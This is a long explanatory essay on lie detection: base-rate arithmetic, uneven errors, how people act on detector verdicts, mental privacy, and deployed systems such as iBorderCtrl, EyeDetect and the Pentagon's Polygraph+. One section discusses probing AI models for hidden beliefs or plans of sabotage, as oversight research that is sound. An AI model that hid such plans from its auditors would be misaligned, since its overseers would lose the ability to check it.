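If half of the 10,000 people lie, the same software flags 3,720 liars and 1,280 honest people, so about three in four flagged people lied. This share is higher than before because far more of the people tested are liars, not because the software is more accurate.

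| Liars among 10,000 people | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 2,557 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 74 | 2,534 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 744 | 2,304 | 24.4% |
| 5,000 | 3,720 | 1,280 | 74.4% |

The general formula for the last column is

share of flagged people who lied = *t b* / (*t b* + *f* (1 − *b*))

where *t* is the true positive rate, *f* is the false positive rate and *b* is the base rate. Another way to see it is that a flag multiplies the odds that someone lied by *t*/*f*, here 0.744/0.256, or about 2.9. Odds of 1 to 99 become 2.9 to 99, which is still very unlikely. Even odds become 2.9 to 1.

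Laboratory studies often resemble the bottom row, because researchers collect equal numbers of lies and truths. An employer screening applicants about serious misconduct is probably nearer the top. A classifier could adjust to a low base rate by flagging fewer people, but those in the review did not adjust enough. When 90% of the statements in a dataset were of one kind, the classifiers' average accuracy was 83.6%, whereas giving every statement the more common label would have scored 90%.

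The US National Research Council applied the same reasoning to the polygraph in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its committee examined 57 studies and concluded that tests about a specific incident could detect lies much better than chance, though far from perfectly. It was more critical of screening, where examiners question employees without asking about a particular incident. In the committee's example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. A polygraph test with an AUROC of 0.90, set to catch eight of them, would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees. The committee judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in security screening.

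Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed the later research in *Current Status of Forensic Lie Detection With the Comparison Question Technique* (2019). They found that its quality had changed little and that the committee's main conclusions still stood.

### Uneven errors

Detectors may wrongly flag honest people from some groups more often than others. About 82% of the reports in the review used only English-language data, and signs of lying can vary with language and culture. In their summary of earlier research, Velutharambath and colleagues note that liars tend to use "I" and "me" less often in individualistic cultures but more often in collectivistic ones. A classifier that learned the first pattern would tend to mistake honest people from collectivistic cultures for liars, and liars for honest people. Classifiers trained within one culture also do better there than those trained in another.

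Speaking a second language takes extra mental effort, which can make a person's account simpler and less detailed. Many detectors treat both traits as signs of lying, so an asylum seeker who tells the truth in a language learned as an adult could look more deceptive than a native speaker telling the same story.

An overall error rate can hide a difference between groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that second-language speakers make up a tenth of the honest people tested, and that the software wrongly flags 45% of them and 23.4% of everyone else. The overall false positive rate is then 25.6%. A buyer shown only that rate could not distinguish this detector from one that wrongly flagged 25.6% of each group.

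There is less evidence on disability. The review did not compare accuracy for disabled and non-disabled people. Someone with a condition that affects memory or speech might also give short accounts with few details, so the same mechanism could raise the error rate for them, but this is an inference.

### What people do with a machine's verdict

A detector's mistake leads to an accusation only if someone acts on it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested whether having a detector makes people more willing to accuse others. They first asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus for a convincing lie. They then used the 1,536 statements that passed quality checks to train a classifier based on BERT. It was right 66.9% of the time. It recognised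 80.8% of lies, but it also flagged 47.1% of true statements as lies.

The researchers then recruited 2,040 other people as judges and randomly split them into four groups of 510. Each judge read one statement and decided whether it was true, with a £0.50 bonus for being right. The judges knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. One group had no detector, another always saw the detector's verdict, and a third could buy the verdict for £0.05. Judges in the fourth group could ask to buy it, but the researchers told those who did that it was unavailable and refunded them.

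| Group | Judges who made an accusation | Share of accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 19.2% | 40.8% |
| Verdict always shown | 30.4% | 60.7% |
| Verdict for sale | 31.8% | 51.2% |
| Verdict requested but withheld | 23.1% | 46.6% |

In the group that could buy a verdict, 31% of the judges did so, and 58% of those buyers accused the writer of lying, three times the 19% rate among judges with no detector. This comparison exaggerates the detector's effect because the buyers chose to use it and may already have been more suspicious. The fourth group provides a fairer baseline, since 28% of the judges there who asked for a verdict but did not get one made an accusation. Receiving the verdict therefore roughly doubled the accusation rate among judges who wanted it.

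Judges who bought the detector's verdict followed it 85% of the time when it called a statement a lie. Judges who were shown the verdict without asking for it followed only 40% of the verdicts that called a statement a lie, but 87% of those that called a statement true. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a detector may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto the machine. People were also more likely to request a verdict if they thought the detector was better than the average person at spotting lies, which suggests that at least some of them wanted to be accurate.

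Most of the additional accusations in this experiment were correct. The percentages imply that judges without a detector made 98 accusations, 58 of them false. Those who always saw the detector's verdict made 155, 61 of them false, and those who could buy it made 162, 79 of them false. But half of the statements in the experiment were lies. If only 1% had been lies, about one in 59 of the detector's flags would have been correct, and anyone who followed most of them would have accused many honest people.

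Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, appear to have found that people relied too little on AI verdicts. They showed 373 people ten statements each, on subjects such as car accidents and surgery, along with a fictitious AI model's verdicts. Some learned that the model was 89% accurate, and others that it was 54% accurate. Participants relied more on the better model, but the more confident a verdict was, the more they departed from it, especially if it was an accusation. Their involvement either left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

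The two experiments' results can be reconciled. People resisted accepting accusations when they received a verdict without asking, as everyone did in the second experiment and one group of judges did in the first. The over-reliance appeared among the minority in the first experiment who asked for a verdict. A manager who pastes an employee's email into a chatbot and asks whether it is honest is also asking for a verdict.

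These results also weaken the common suggestion that a human should check each verdict. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which software alone was 69% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts. Reluctance to accuse lowers accuracy when half of the statements are lies. When lies are rare, that reluctance would prevent many false accusations, but the people most likely to use a detector may be the least reluctant to accuse.

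### Whether a flag can be just a reason to look further

Supporters of lie detection can fairly reply that a flag only tells investigators where to look, so it is not an accusation. In the example with 100 liars among 10,000 people, investigating the roughly 2,600 people the software flagged would turn up 74 liars, while investigating the same number at random would turn up about 26. If investigators then check a travel booking or a bank record, and ignore the flag when judging that evidence, the detector has saved them some effort.

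The reply is most convincing for AI systems. Cooney and colleagues think it is plausible that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, which they call the "weak hope". The "strong hope" is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance it does not believe it has a certain goal, and they consider this far out of reach. An auditor who gets a flag can rerun the conversation with small changes, read the reasoning trace and try other tools. A false alarm takes up the auditor's time and computing power.

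People are harder to investigate, and a second detector would not help much. Suppose everyone the software flagged took another, equally accurate test whose errors were unrelated to the first's. It would flag about 55 liars and 649 honest people, so only about one in 13 people who failed both tests would have lied. People would have to fail five such tests before most of those still flagged were liars, and by then only 23 of the original 100 liars would remain. Real tests would probably do worse because their errors overlap. For example, both classifiers would detect the lack of detail in a second-language speaker's account.

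An interview might produce better evidence, but the flag can influence the interview too. Polygraph examiners already mainly press people who have failed the test to confess. An interviewer who requested the verdict may, like the buyers in the experiment, start out inclined to believe it. Independent records would be a better check, but people often turn to a lie detector because they have no such records.

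In some settings, nobody would check whether the detector had flagged someone wrongly. An employer with 200 applicants for one job has little reason to check, because it can reject the flagged applicants and choose from the others. Honest applicants who were flagged may never learn why they were rejected.

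## Objections that hold even if the detector is accurate

A perfect lie detector would flag every statement that its speaker believes to be false and would never flag an honest one. Nobody would have to worry about error rates, but Hans Linde, a justice on the Oregon Supreme Court, wrote in 1987 that he would not be surprised if unease about lie detectors grew once they became accurate. He thought they threatened to turn people into "electrochemical systems to be certified as truthful or mendacious by a machine". Fox (2009), in *The Right to Silence as Protecting Mental Control*, tries to explain this unease.

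No accurate lie detector exists. Greely, in *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection*, warns that discussing the implications of effective lie detection may lead some readers to think it is ready for use. Imagining a perfect detector still helps separate the objections that better technology could answer from those it could not.

Even an accurate detector would show only whether speakers believe what they say, not whether it is true. An eyewitness who misremembers a face would pass the test, and so would a guilty man who has convinced himself that he is innocent.

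### The mental-privacy argument

Mental privacy is a person's claim to decide which of their thoughts others learn. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom BioEdge's *The coming battle over brain scans in the courtroom* quotes, says that people think of their thoughts as part of a private zone and expect to choose whom they let into it. The argument against lie detectors that follows from this idea has three premises:

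1. People are entitled to decide which of their thoughts to disclose.
2. A lie detector discloses a thought that someone has decided to keep private.
3. Disclosing a person's thoughts against their decision wrongs them.
4. Therefore using a lie detector on people without their consent wrongs them.

One objection to the first premise is that nobody has a right to lie about material facts, meaning those the other person is entitled to rely on. If a man selling a car says the brakes work when he knows they don't, a detector that exposes him takes away nothing he had a right to.

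This is a good objection to a right to lie, but the premise only requires a right not to disclose. The seller could have declined to discuss the brakes, and the buyer could have decided not to buy. The objection also doesn't justify asking questions that the questioner has no right to ask. A job applicant who falsely denies being pregnant has lied, but the employer had no right to know.

Sometimes a person can keep a secret only by lying, because silence would give it away. If a man's colleagues ask him whether he is gay and he refuses to answer, they may well take the refusal as a yes. Sen and colleagues argue that people have a right to tell non-malicious lies, which often protect the speaker or someone else. Pablo Ibbieta's answer to the Fascist guards would have been such a lie if his guess about the cemetery had been wrong. The first premise is therefore most plausible when the questioner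 has no right to an answer, and least plausible when someone has chosen to make a statement that others will rely on.

Many people seem to share the intuition behind the argument. Sen and colleagues asked 129 people whether it should be legal to use lie detection technology on someone without first getting their consent. A narrow majority of 69 were opposed, while 33 were in favour and 27 were neutral.

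### What twenty yes-or-no answers reveal

One objection to the second premise is that a lie detector doesn't disclose thoughts at all. It gives a yes-or-no verdict on a statement the person chose to make, which seems far from reading their mind.

A questioner can learn more by asking several questions, even if one verdict reveals little. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so *n* answers can distinguish between 2ⁿ possibilities. Ten answers can distinguish between 1,024, and twenty between 1,048,576.

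Suppose a government wants to know which of its 1,000 officials spoke to a journalist. An interrogator shows the journalist a list of the officials and asks whether the source is in the top half. The journalist says no. If the detector flags the answer as a lie, the source is in the top half, and if it doesn't, the source is in the bottom half. The interrogator then divides the half containing the source in two and asks again. After ten questions, only one name is left. Answering "no" every time doesn't protect the source, and "I don't know" would not help either, because the detector would flag that as a lie too.

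Most questions reveal less than this because one answer is much more likely than the other. If the probability of a true "yes" is *p*, the average information from a reliable answer, measured in bits, is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A yes-or-no question gives one bit of information when both answers are equally likely (*p* = 0.5), but only about 0.08 bits on average when the chance of a true "yes" is 1%. Asking a randomly chosen person whether they committed a particular murder would therefore usually reveal almost nothing. So how much a detector exposes depends mainly on which questions people may ask with it, and how many.

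This is a problem for the legal proposal by Sen and colleagues. They would ban exposing people's thoughts without consent but would allow detectors that check the honesty of deliberate statements in public, as long as a reasonable person would not find the use offensive. The journalist's ten answers are all deliberate statements, yet together they expose what the journalist wanted to hide. The only defence left is to refuse to answer, so people's protection depends largely on whether they can refuse safely.

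### The right to silence

Courts in many countries let a criminal suspect refuse to answer questions. Fox imagines a safe, painless device that reads an uncooperative suspect's memories with almost perfect precision, to test whether the usual reasons for this right depend on fallible evidence. He concludes that five prominent reasons would no longer apply.

| Reason for the right to silence | What the device would change |
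|---|---|
| Suspects can distort the evidence they are forced to give | The suspect could no longer affect the result |
| Lies by guilty suspects make innocent suspects less credible | No lie could pass as the truth |
| Innocent suspects may do badly under cross-examination | Nerves would not affect the result |
| It is understandable for suspects to lie in their own defence | There would be no lie to excuse |
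| Nobody should have to choose between confessing, contempt of court and perjury | The device needs no answer, so the suspect faces no choice |

Unlike this device, a lie detector needs a statement to test, so the last reason in the table would still partly apply. Perjury would be pointless, but a court that required suspects to speak would still force the guilty to choose between confessing and being punished for their silence.

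Many people would still object to a device that took memories from a suspect by force. Fox concludes that they object because they want to keep control over their own thoughts. He argues that police can take a suspect's blood because it is easily separable from what people think is important about themselves, whereas thoughts make each person an individual with a continuous life story.

Mike Redmayne, whose work Fox cites, offers a competing account. He argues that the right to silence allows defendants to distance themselves from their own prosecution. That reason would also hold if the detector were perfectly accurate. But it gives no grounds for treating speech differently from blood samples, a difference Fox wants to explain.

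Brennan-Marquez, in *A Modest Defense of Mind Reading*, argues the opposite, that mind-reading devices are constitutional. In his view, evidence counts as testimony, and so falls under the American privilege against self-incrimination, only if the suspect communicates something. A scan of someone who sits in silence could then be more like a blood test than a forced confession. Fox agrees that current American doctrine probably leads to this result, but he considers that a reason to change the doctrine. They disagree partly about whether the privilege should protect people from having to speak against themselves or protect their control over what others learn. A silent scan may be acceptable under the first reading, but under the second it is worse than forced speech because the suspect cannot resist it.

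In *Incriminating Thoughts*, Farahany (2012) argues that the law's division of evidence into testimony and physical evidence is too crude. She proposes four categories: characteristics that identify a person, responses that occur without conscious processing, memorialised evidence such as papers and memories, and things people say, whether aloud or silently to themselves. A lie detector that compared a spoken answer with an automatic bodily or brain response would draw on at least two of these categories.

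Fox relies heavily on people's intuitions, which may be a poor guide to a technology that nobody has used. He replies that fiction such as *1984* and *Minority Report* has already led people to think about governments reading minds, so their intuitions probably wouldn't change much if the technology became real. But Shen (2013) warns that discussing these two stories too much can detach legal debate from scientific reality. Both depict oppressive uses of mind-reading, so people who know it mainly from them may never have considered a use they would welcome, such as freeing an innocent prisoner.

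Some interests may also outweigh a person's control over their own thoughts. Courts can order people to testify about what they saw, and American prosecutors can compel even self-incriminating testimony if they grant immunity. Fox answers that immunity prevents the state from using the testimony against the person, but the person has still been forced to disclose it. The third premise of the mental-privacy argument is easier to defend in a weaker form, in which disclosing someone's thoughts against their will needs a strong justification, much as searching their home does.

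### An innocent suspect who volunteers

If control is what matters, a suspect should be free to take the test. Fox would allow defendants to use brain imaging to clear themselves. He would also forbid prosecutors from commenting on a refusal and have judges tell jurors to draw no conclusions from it.

Refusing the test becomes stronger evidence of guilt as more innocent people volunteer. Suppose police suspect 20 people, ten of whom are guilty. Nine of the innocent suspects take the test and pass, and the other 11 suspects refuse. Ten of those 11 are guilty, so a suspect who refuses is now 91% likely to be guilty, up from 50% before anyone volunteered.

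Fox's rule would require jurors to ignore this evidence to protect the one innocent suspect who refused, who might have spent the night of the crime with a lover and want to keep the affair private. The rule is worth having, but it is hard to enforce because nobody can see what jurors are thinking. It also wouldn't control whom the police investigate further.

It can also be unclear whether someone has really volunteered. In 2008, police in the Indian state of Maharashtra arrested Aditi Sharma, a 24-year-old student, on suspicion of poisoning her former fiancé with arsenic. Fox recounts that they asked her to take a brain test and she agreed. Officers attached 32 electrodes to her head and read out statements such as "I bought arsenic" while she sat in silence. The judge concluded from the results that she remembered committing the murder and sentenced her to life in prison. Although she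 had agreed to the test, Fox uses the case as an example of taking thoughts from an unwilling suspect. He may be right that agreement in custody means little, but the same doubt would apply to any suspect in custody who asks for a test.

*Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection* (Greely and Illes, 2007) mentions a woman who was going to take a brain-scan lie test on American television, reportedly to prove to her husband that she had been faithful. The programme cancelled the segment because she changed her mind. She may have had many reasons, including not wanting to discuss her marriage on television. But once she had offered to take the test, her husband might have found it hard to treat her refusal as neutral.

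### When an optional test stops being optional

The same pressure can build across a whole workforce. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explains it with a standard example from economics. A seller has a crate that holds up to 100 oranges, and the buyer can't count them before paying. The seller may stay silent about the number but faces stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because a buyer would assume that a silent seller had fewer. A seller with 99 then has the same reason to speak, since the silent sellers now have 99 at most. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a seller with one orange has nothing to gain by speaking.

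Even if it were voluntary, a test with a perfect lie detector could pressure employees into revealing their secrets. Suppose a company offers to test its staff on how many hours they have falsely claimed to have worked this year. Those with no false hours take the test first, so the manager assumes that anyone who refuses has at least one. An employee with one false hour then takes it too, because she would rather prove it was only one than have the manager suspect forty. The same reasoning then applies to employees with two false hours, then three, until almost everyone has taken the test.

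This process needs the detector, because without it anyone could claim to be honest. The detector would also remove one of the limits on unraveling that Peppet describes. A seller who doesn't know how many oranges are in the crate normally can't prove that, so a buyer can't tell whether a silent seller doesn't know the number or is hiding a low count. With a perfect detector, the seller could say "I don't know" and be believed.

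Other limits would remain. If tests were expensive, fewer people would take them. Social norms can discourage disclosure too. Peppet cites a study of about 3,000 applicants to American colleges that let them choose whether to submit their SAT scores. African-American and female applicants were more likely to withhold their scores, even reasonably good ones. The researchers suggested that a norm against disclosure had developed because these groups saw the test as biased. Employees might develop a similar norm if their union asked them all to refuse a lie detector. But Peppet doubts that norms will usually hold when the information is worth a lot of money.

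A lie-detection test may wrong employees even if they consent to it. Dennis Cohen, a New York county judge whom Sen and colleagues interviewed, said that the new tests would never amount to an unreasonable search because people would take them voluntarily, as they do with polygraphs. But Peppet questions whether disclosure is voluntary when silence can count against a person. One of his students was frustrated to learn that another woman was telling employers in interviews that she did not want children for the next five years. Every other female candidate then had to say something similar or risk employers drawing conclusions from her silence. An accurate lie detector would also expose candidates who wanted children but said otherwise.

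A reasonable counterargument is that honest employees bear some of the cost of false claims, and a dishonest colleague has no obvious right to hide among them. Peppet acknowledges this kind of objection, using the example of bad drivers whose premiums safer drivers help to pay. The argument works well for hours worked, which the employer is entitled to know about, but not for pregnancy, illness or union membership. An employee who refuses a test may be worried about being asked about those, not hours.

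Peppet compares three kinds of rule for limiting unraveling. "Don't ask" rules forbid the employer from requesting the information, but they do little to stop employees with good news from offering it. "Don't tell" rules forbid people from disclosing it, which seriously restricts their speech. He thinks "don't use" rules are the most promising, because an employee gains nothing from a test result that the employer must ignore. He admits that these rules are paternalistic, since they stop two willing parties from making a deal.

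Oravec (2022), in *The emergence of “truth machines”?*, recommends the simpler solution that employers stop using technological lie detectors altogether if they can. She notes that accused employees often take such tests voluntarily to support their claims of innocence. But she worries that employees would lose control over how their thoughts are represented, and argues that mental privacy helps people become autonomous and think critically. A complete ban would prevent unraveling better than a rule about how managers use the results, but it would also deny innocent employees a test that might save their jobs.

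### A ruler who tests officials for loyalty

A president who fears a coup might test officials with questions such as "Have you discussed removing the president?" or "Would you refuse an order to fire on protesters?" He could then dismiss anyone who gave the wrong answer, before they had done anything.

A ruler wouldn't need to test everyone. Suppose each official has a 10% chance of being tested each month, independently of the others, and ten officials are plotting against him. The probability that none of them is tested in a given month is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the probability that all ten escape testing for three months is about 4%. The officials would know this, so most would probably never risk starting a plot.

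Consent does little to solve this problem. Officials might freely agree to be tested in return for power and a good salary, and the mental-privacy argument would then be weak. But the main victims would be other people, such as the protesters, who depend on some officials being willing to refuse orders. At present, a ruler has a reason not to give such an order because he can't be sure who would refuse, but a perfect detector could remove that uncertainty.

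Democratic governments also have good reasons to test some officials, for example to find foreign spies. But the same technology could be used to ask whether officials are personally loyal to the president, which is a different question from whether they work for a foreign government. It therefore matters who chooses the questions and whether the president has to answer any. Voters might want to ask whether he intends to leave office if he loses the next election. Testing rulers as well as officials could protect a democracy, but a ruler who controls the detector is unlikely to agree to be tested.

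### Clearing the innocent and keeping promises

The benefits of accurate detection could be just as large. Greely thinks effective lie detection could transform society, particularly the legal system, in ways that are good, bad or most likely mixed. An innocent person with no alibi often has only their own word, and a perfect detector would give others a reason to believe it. A prisoner convicted on a false accusation could ask that he and his accuser both be tested. If the detector showed that the accuser was lying and the prisoner was telling the truth, a court would have a strong reason to reopen the case.

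Accurate detection would also help people whose claims others tend to doubt, such as asylum seekers who fled without documents. If they aren't allowed to use it, an official might decide their case on a hunch. Anyone who would ban even a perfect detector has to explain to these people why protecting other people's privacy justifies that risk.

Rivals might use a detector to make their promises credible. Suppose two countries have agreed to destroy a type of weapon, and each must decide whether to comply or cheat. A country gets 4 points if both comply, 0 if it complies and the other cheats, and 3 if it cheats, whatever the other does. If *p* is the probability that the other country will comply, complying is worth 4*p* points on average, so a country should comply only if *p* is more than 75%. Both would be better off if both complied, but suspicion alone could lead both to cheat. If their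 leaders took a perfect test and each truthfully said they intended to comply, *p* could rise enough for the agreement to hold.

The detector would not help if a country always gained more by cheating than by complying, because a self-interested leader would intend to cheat and the detector would only reveal that intention. Inspectors would be needed even if a leader sincerely intended to comply. The leader might later change their mind or lose power, and a government could hide a secret weapons programme from its leader so that the leader could honestly deny it.

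Rivals with roughly equal power can insist that both sides take the test and agree on the questions beforehand. Refusing would look suspicious here too, but the resulting pressure on a government to prove it was keeping its word seems much easier to defend than pressure on an employee to reveal private plans.

### Why reading an AI system might be different

Researchers who train activation probes read a model's internal states without its permission, but few would let their employer do the same to them. People might justify this double standard by citing differences in moral status, consent, ownership and power. Some of these justifications would fail if AI systems had interests of their own.

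A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. If a language model has no experiences and nothing can go well or badly for it, reading its activations can't wrong it. This is the simplest justification for reading them, but it would no longer be enough if models had interests. Even then, a model might be able to suffer without caring who reads its activations. Fox bases the human claim to privacy on a continuous life story, which may mean little for a model that developers can copy thousands of times and reset after every conversation. The claim would be stronger for a system that kept its memories for years and formed plans that others could frustrate by reading them.

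Consent is harder to interpret in a model than in a person. A developer can train a model to welcome inspection or to object to it, so its response may show only that the training worked. This matters only if models have interests. If they do, the lack of meaningful consent is a problem, and it doesn't excuse developers from considering those interests. Young children can't give informed consent either, and people who make decisions for them are still supposed to consider their interests.

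Ownership is the weakest justification for inspecting a model. A company that owns a model and the computers it runs on isn't inspecting anyone else's property, but that doesn't settle whether the company can wrong the model. People have duties to the dogs they own, and the law in many countries once allowed people to own other people. If AI systems had interests, their owners would be responsible for respecting those interests.

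Differences in power could still partly justify using lie detectors on AI systems, even if those systems had a claim to privacy. Lie detectors for people usually help someone with more power, such as an employer, police officer or ruler, examine someone with less. Lie detectors for AI could help people check systems that may come to control important infrastructure or make decisions for millions of users. We already expect more openness from powerful people, though their interests matter as much as anyone else's. A risk of serious harm could therefore justify checking whether an AI system was hiding plans for sabotage. Reading everything else would be harder to justify, especially as developers can already retrain or delete a model whenever they like.

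The power justification also depends on who does the reading. If a ruler replaced his officials with AI systems and used probes to confirm that they would obey any order, he would achieve the aim of the loyalty test without reading any human minds, and the protesters would be in as much danger as before.

Reading a model can also expose the people who use it. Cooney and colleagues tested methods on models with hidden beliefs about a user's gender. A company could use similar methods to find out what its own model had inferred about a real user's health or politics. If the inference were correct and the user had chosen to keep that information private, the company would be overriding that choice, whether or not a model can be wronged.

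## Lie detectors already used on people, and the laws that limit them

Companies and governments have tried new lie detectors on people without waiting for an accurate one. Over the past decade they have tested travellers, job applicants, police recruits and military staff with software that judges honesty from the face or eyes. None of these systems appears to come from research on AI models that lie, but they are still the best evidence of how a detector spreads to new groups of people and what stops it.

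### An animated border guard

The European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project on automated border checks that ran from 2016 to 2019 and planned trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would answer questions at home over a webcam from a computer-animated border guard adapted to their gender, ethnicity and language. According to a European Commission description in Popular Science's *Here’s how an AI lie detector can tell when you’re fibbing*, the software analysed "micro-expressions", very brief facial movements, for signs of lying.

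There was little evidence that this worked. The lie-detection component grew out of Silent Talker, which researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University invented in the early 2000s. They tried the border version on only about 30 volunteers and reported that it was right roughly three times in four. When a journalist tried it in 2019, it wrongly flagged her as lying.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU agency that funded the project for its documents, including those on ethics and legality. The agency withheld many of them to protect the partners' commercial interests, and Breyer sued. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. It found that the agency had not properly considered whether it could release some of the documents, but let it keep commercially sensitive material secret. The court accepted that the public has an interest in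 debating such technology, but thought that publishing the results after the project would largely satisfy that interest. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023, and neither court considered whether it was lawful to test travellers for lies.

iBorderCtrl stopped when its funding ended, not because of a ruling, and the EU never put the lie detector into regular use. Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026), an article in Hungarian, reports that both iBorderCtrl and a similar American system called AVATAR quietly died out.

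### How an eye-tracking test spread

EyeDetect, which the American company Converus launched in 2014, has lasted much longer. The person taking the test answers questions on a screen while an infrared camera records their pupils and eye movements, and software turns the recording into a credibility score. The theory is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth and that the effort shows in the eyes.

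By 2018 Converus claimed 86% accuracy for EyeDetect and almost 500 customers in 40 countries, most of whom used it to screen job applicants, according to WIRED's *An Eye Scanning Lie Detector Is Forging a Dystopian Future*. FedEx in Panama and Uber in Mexico used it to look for drivers with criminal histories. The credit agency Experian tested its staff in Colombia to check whether they were altering records to get loans for relatives. Hot Air's *The race to create a perfect lie detector* (2019), a repost from the Guardian, says police in Northumbria, England, were trying it on sex offenders to measure their rehabilitation. It's hard to see how one accuracy figure could apply to all of these uses, because a driver's convictions are on record but there is no record of whether an offender has changed.

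In its first field test, in Colombia, Converus's EyeDetect seemed to work on well-educated people applying to an airline but was ineffective on less-educated applicants to security companies. Converus decided not to publish the results, but its chief scientist, John Kircher, told WIRED about them, according to *U.S. State Department tapped special ops contractor to vet Haitian police* (Poulson, 2026). The Intercept (2023) reported that in 2020 even a member of the company's advisory board expressed doubts about the test's reliability.

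The US Defense Department also kept working on EyeDetect despite disappointing results. By 2022 its researchers were testing it at the Defense Intelligence Agency on people in specialised training, and the department's own budget documents called the results mixed. The researchers then commissioned a national laboratory to write a new algorithm for scoring the data, and Congress added $3 million for the work in the 2023 budget. Field trials followed, including one on issues relevant to the Texas-Mexico border. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* traces this history through successive budgets and finds no new money for the project in the 2026 budget.

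### Vetting police recruits in Haiti

In March 2026 the US State Department signed a contract worth up to $2.3 million for EyeDetect equipment and training at its embassy in Haiti. The equipment and training were meant to help vet recruits to the Haitian National Police, which wanted to hire about 5,000 officers and keep out people with gang links. Steven Frazer, the chief executive of Converus, told Poulson that there were about 15 EyeDetect stations and that each test took 30 to 40 minutes. Applicants took EyeDetect first, and those who got further in the process took a polygraph.

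Frazer said that EyeDetect was 88% accurate. If that rate holds for honest applicants, 120 of every 1,000 would fail. He said the police were willing to accept this because "there is always somebody else in line right behind them". They had told him that 200 to 300 people applied for every post.

He also claimed that EyeDetect and the polygraph were 99% accurate together, although he put the polygraph's own accuracy at only 40% to 70%. Poulson points out that these figures are inconsistent. Even if the polygraph is right 70% of the time, EyeDetect is wrong 12% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both tests will be wrong about 3.6% of people (0.12 × 0.30).

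The tests would also disagree about more than a third of applicants, so the result depends on how the police handle disagreements. Assuming that each test is equally accurate on liars and honest people, only 61.6% of honest applicants would pass both (0.88 × 0.70), so the police would turn away 38% of them by rejecting anyone who failed either test. If they rejected only applicants who failed both, 38% of liars would get through.

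These figures are all based on the company's own claim, and nobody seems to have published independent results from Haiti. The unpublished Colombian test is a reason to doubt the claim in Haiti, since many applicants may have had little schooling. Most of what is known about the programme, including how far it had got by May 2026, also comes from Poulson's interview with Frazer.

### A job interview that became a lie detector case

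An employer may be accused of using a lie detector even if the product it bought wasn't sold as one. In January 2021 Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job in Massachusetts with the pharmacy chain CVS. CVS interviewed him through HireVue, a service that records and assesses video interviews. Applicants answered questions such as "what does integrity mean to you?" Software then analysed their expressions, tone of voice and eye contact, among other things, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *CVS Settles Prospective Employee Lie Detector Lawsuit*. CVS didn't hire Baker, who later learned about the analysis and sued in 2023.

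Massachusetts prohibits employers from making a lie detector test a condition of employment and requires them to tell every applicant about the prohibition. In his *Second Amended Complaint* against CVS, Baker said that he hadn't known the interview was a lie detector test and wouldn't have taken part if he had. CVS asked the court to dismiss the claim about the missing notice, arguing that individuals couldn't sue over the notice and that Baker had suffered no real harm.

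Judge Patti Saris let the claim go ahead in February 2024. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, she found it plausible that CVS's failure to give Baker the notice had led him to take part in the interview. Her ruling decided only whether he could sue. Baker settled with CVS that July, on his own behalf only. No court decided whether the interview was a lie detector test or examined how well the software judged honesty.

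The case encouraged more lawsuits. Within two months, Baker's lawyers had filed class actions against two other retailers over missing notices, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). An employer can break the notice rule without testing anyone, and each violation can cost at least $500 in damages, as Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice* explains. The rule may therefore give lawyers more reason to look for missing posters and forms than to investigate what interview software measures.

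### The Pentagon's new polygraph

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the US government, is seeking $30.3 million over five years, starting with $6.42 million for 2027, for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. According to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026), the money would pay for sensors that take readings without touching the person, machine-learning software that scores the results, and other aids to the examiner's decision. The agency would use them to vet staff and to look for "insider threats", meaning employees who might leak secrets or do other damage.

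The department had already chosen two companies to build prototypes in 2023. One says it can measure heart rate and breathing with an ordinary camera, while the other tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. These readings may be accurate and still not show whether someone is lying. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had examined several remote methods, including radar, thermal imaging and eye tracking. It found most unproven for detecting deception and none mature, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2021).

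Earlier plans went beyond bodily signals. Defense News obtained agency slides from 2021 to 2025 that describe work on software for recognising "deceptive speech". The Air Force had trained an early model on text from Twitter, Reddit and other sources. A flowchart from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer questioning a security clearance applicant while language models process the audio, video and transcript to gauge the applicant's emotions. In July 2026 a Pentagon official still described such models as part of the modernisation.

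The agency gave a different account a few months later, in a statement to Defense News in autumn 2026. It said that active research for what it now called "Modernizing Polygraph" did not include generative AI, large language models, or analysis of voices, micro-expressions and other facial movements, but that it would keep watching such technologies for possible later use.

For now, the statement is evidence that the agency isn't developing a chatbot that judges honesty, but it doesn't show that the agency has decided to do without AI. It doesn't mention the other kinds of AI in the slides, which look for deception in spoken and written language, and the budget still includes AI scoring of the sensor readings. The agency declined to explain the scope of the renamed project, so the project may be only part of Polygraph Next.

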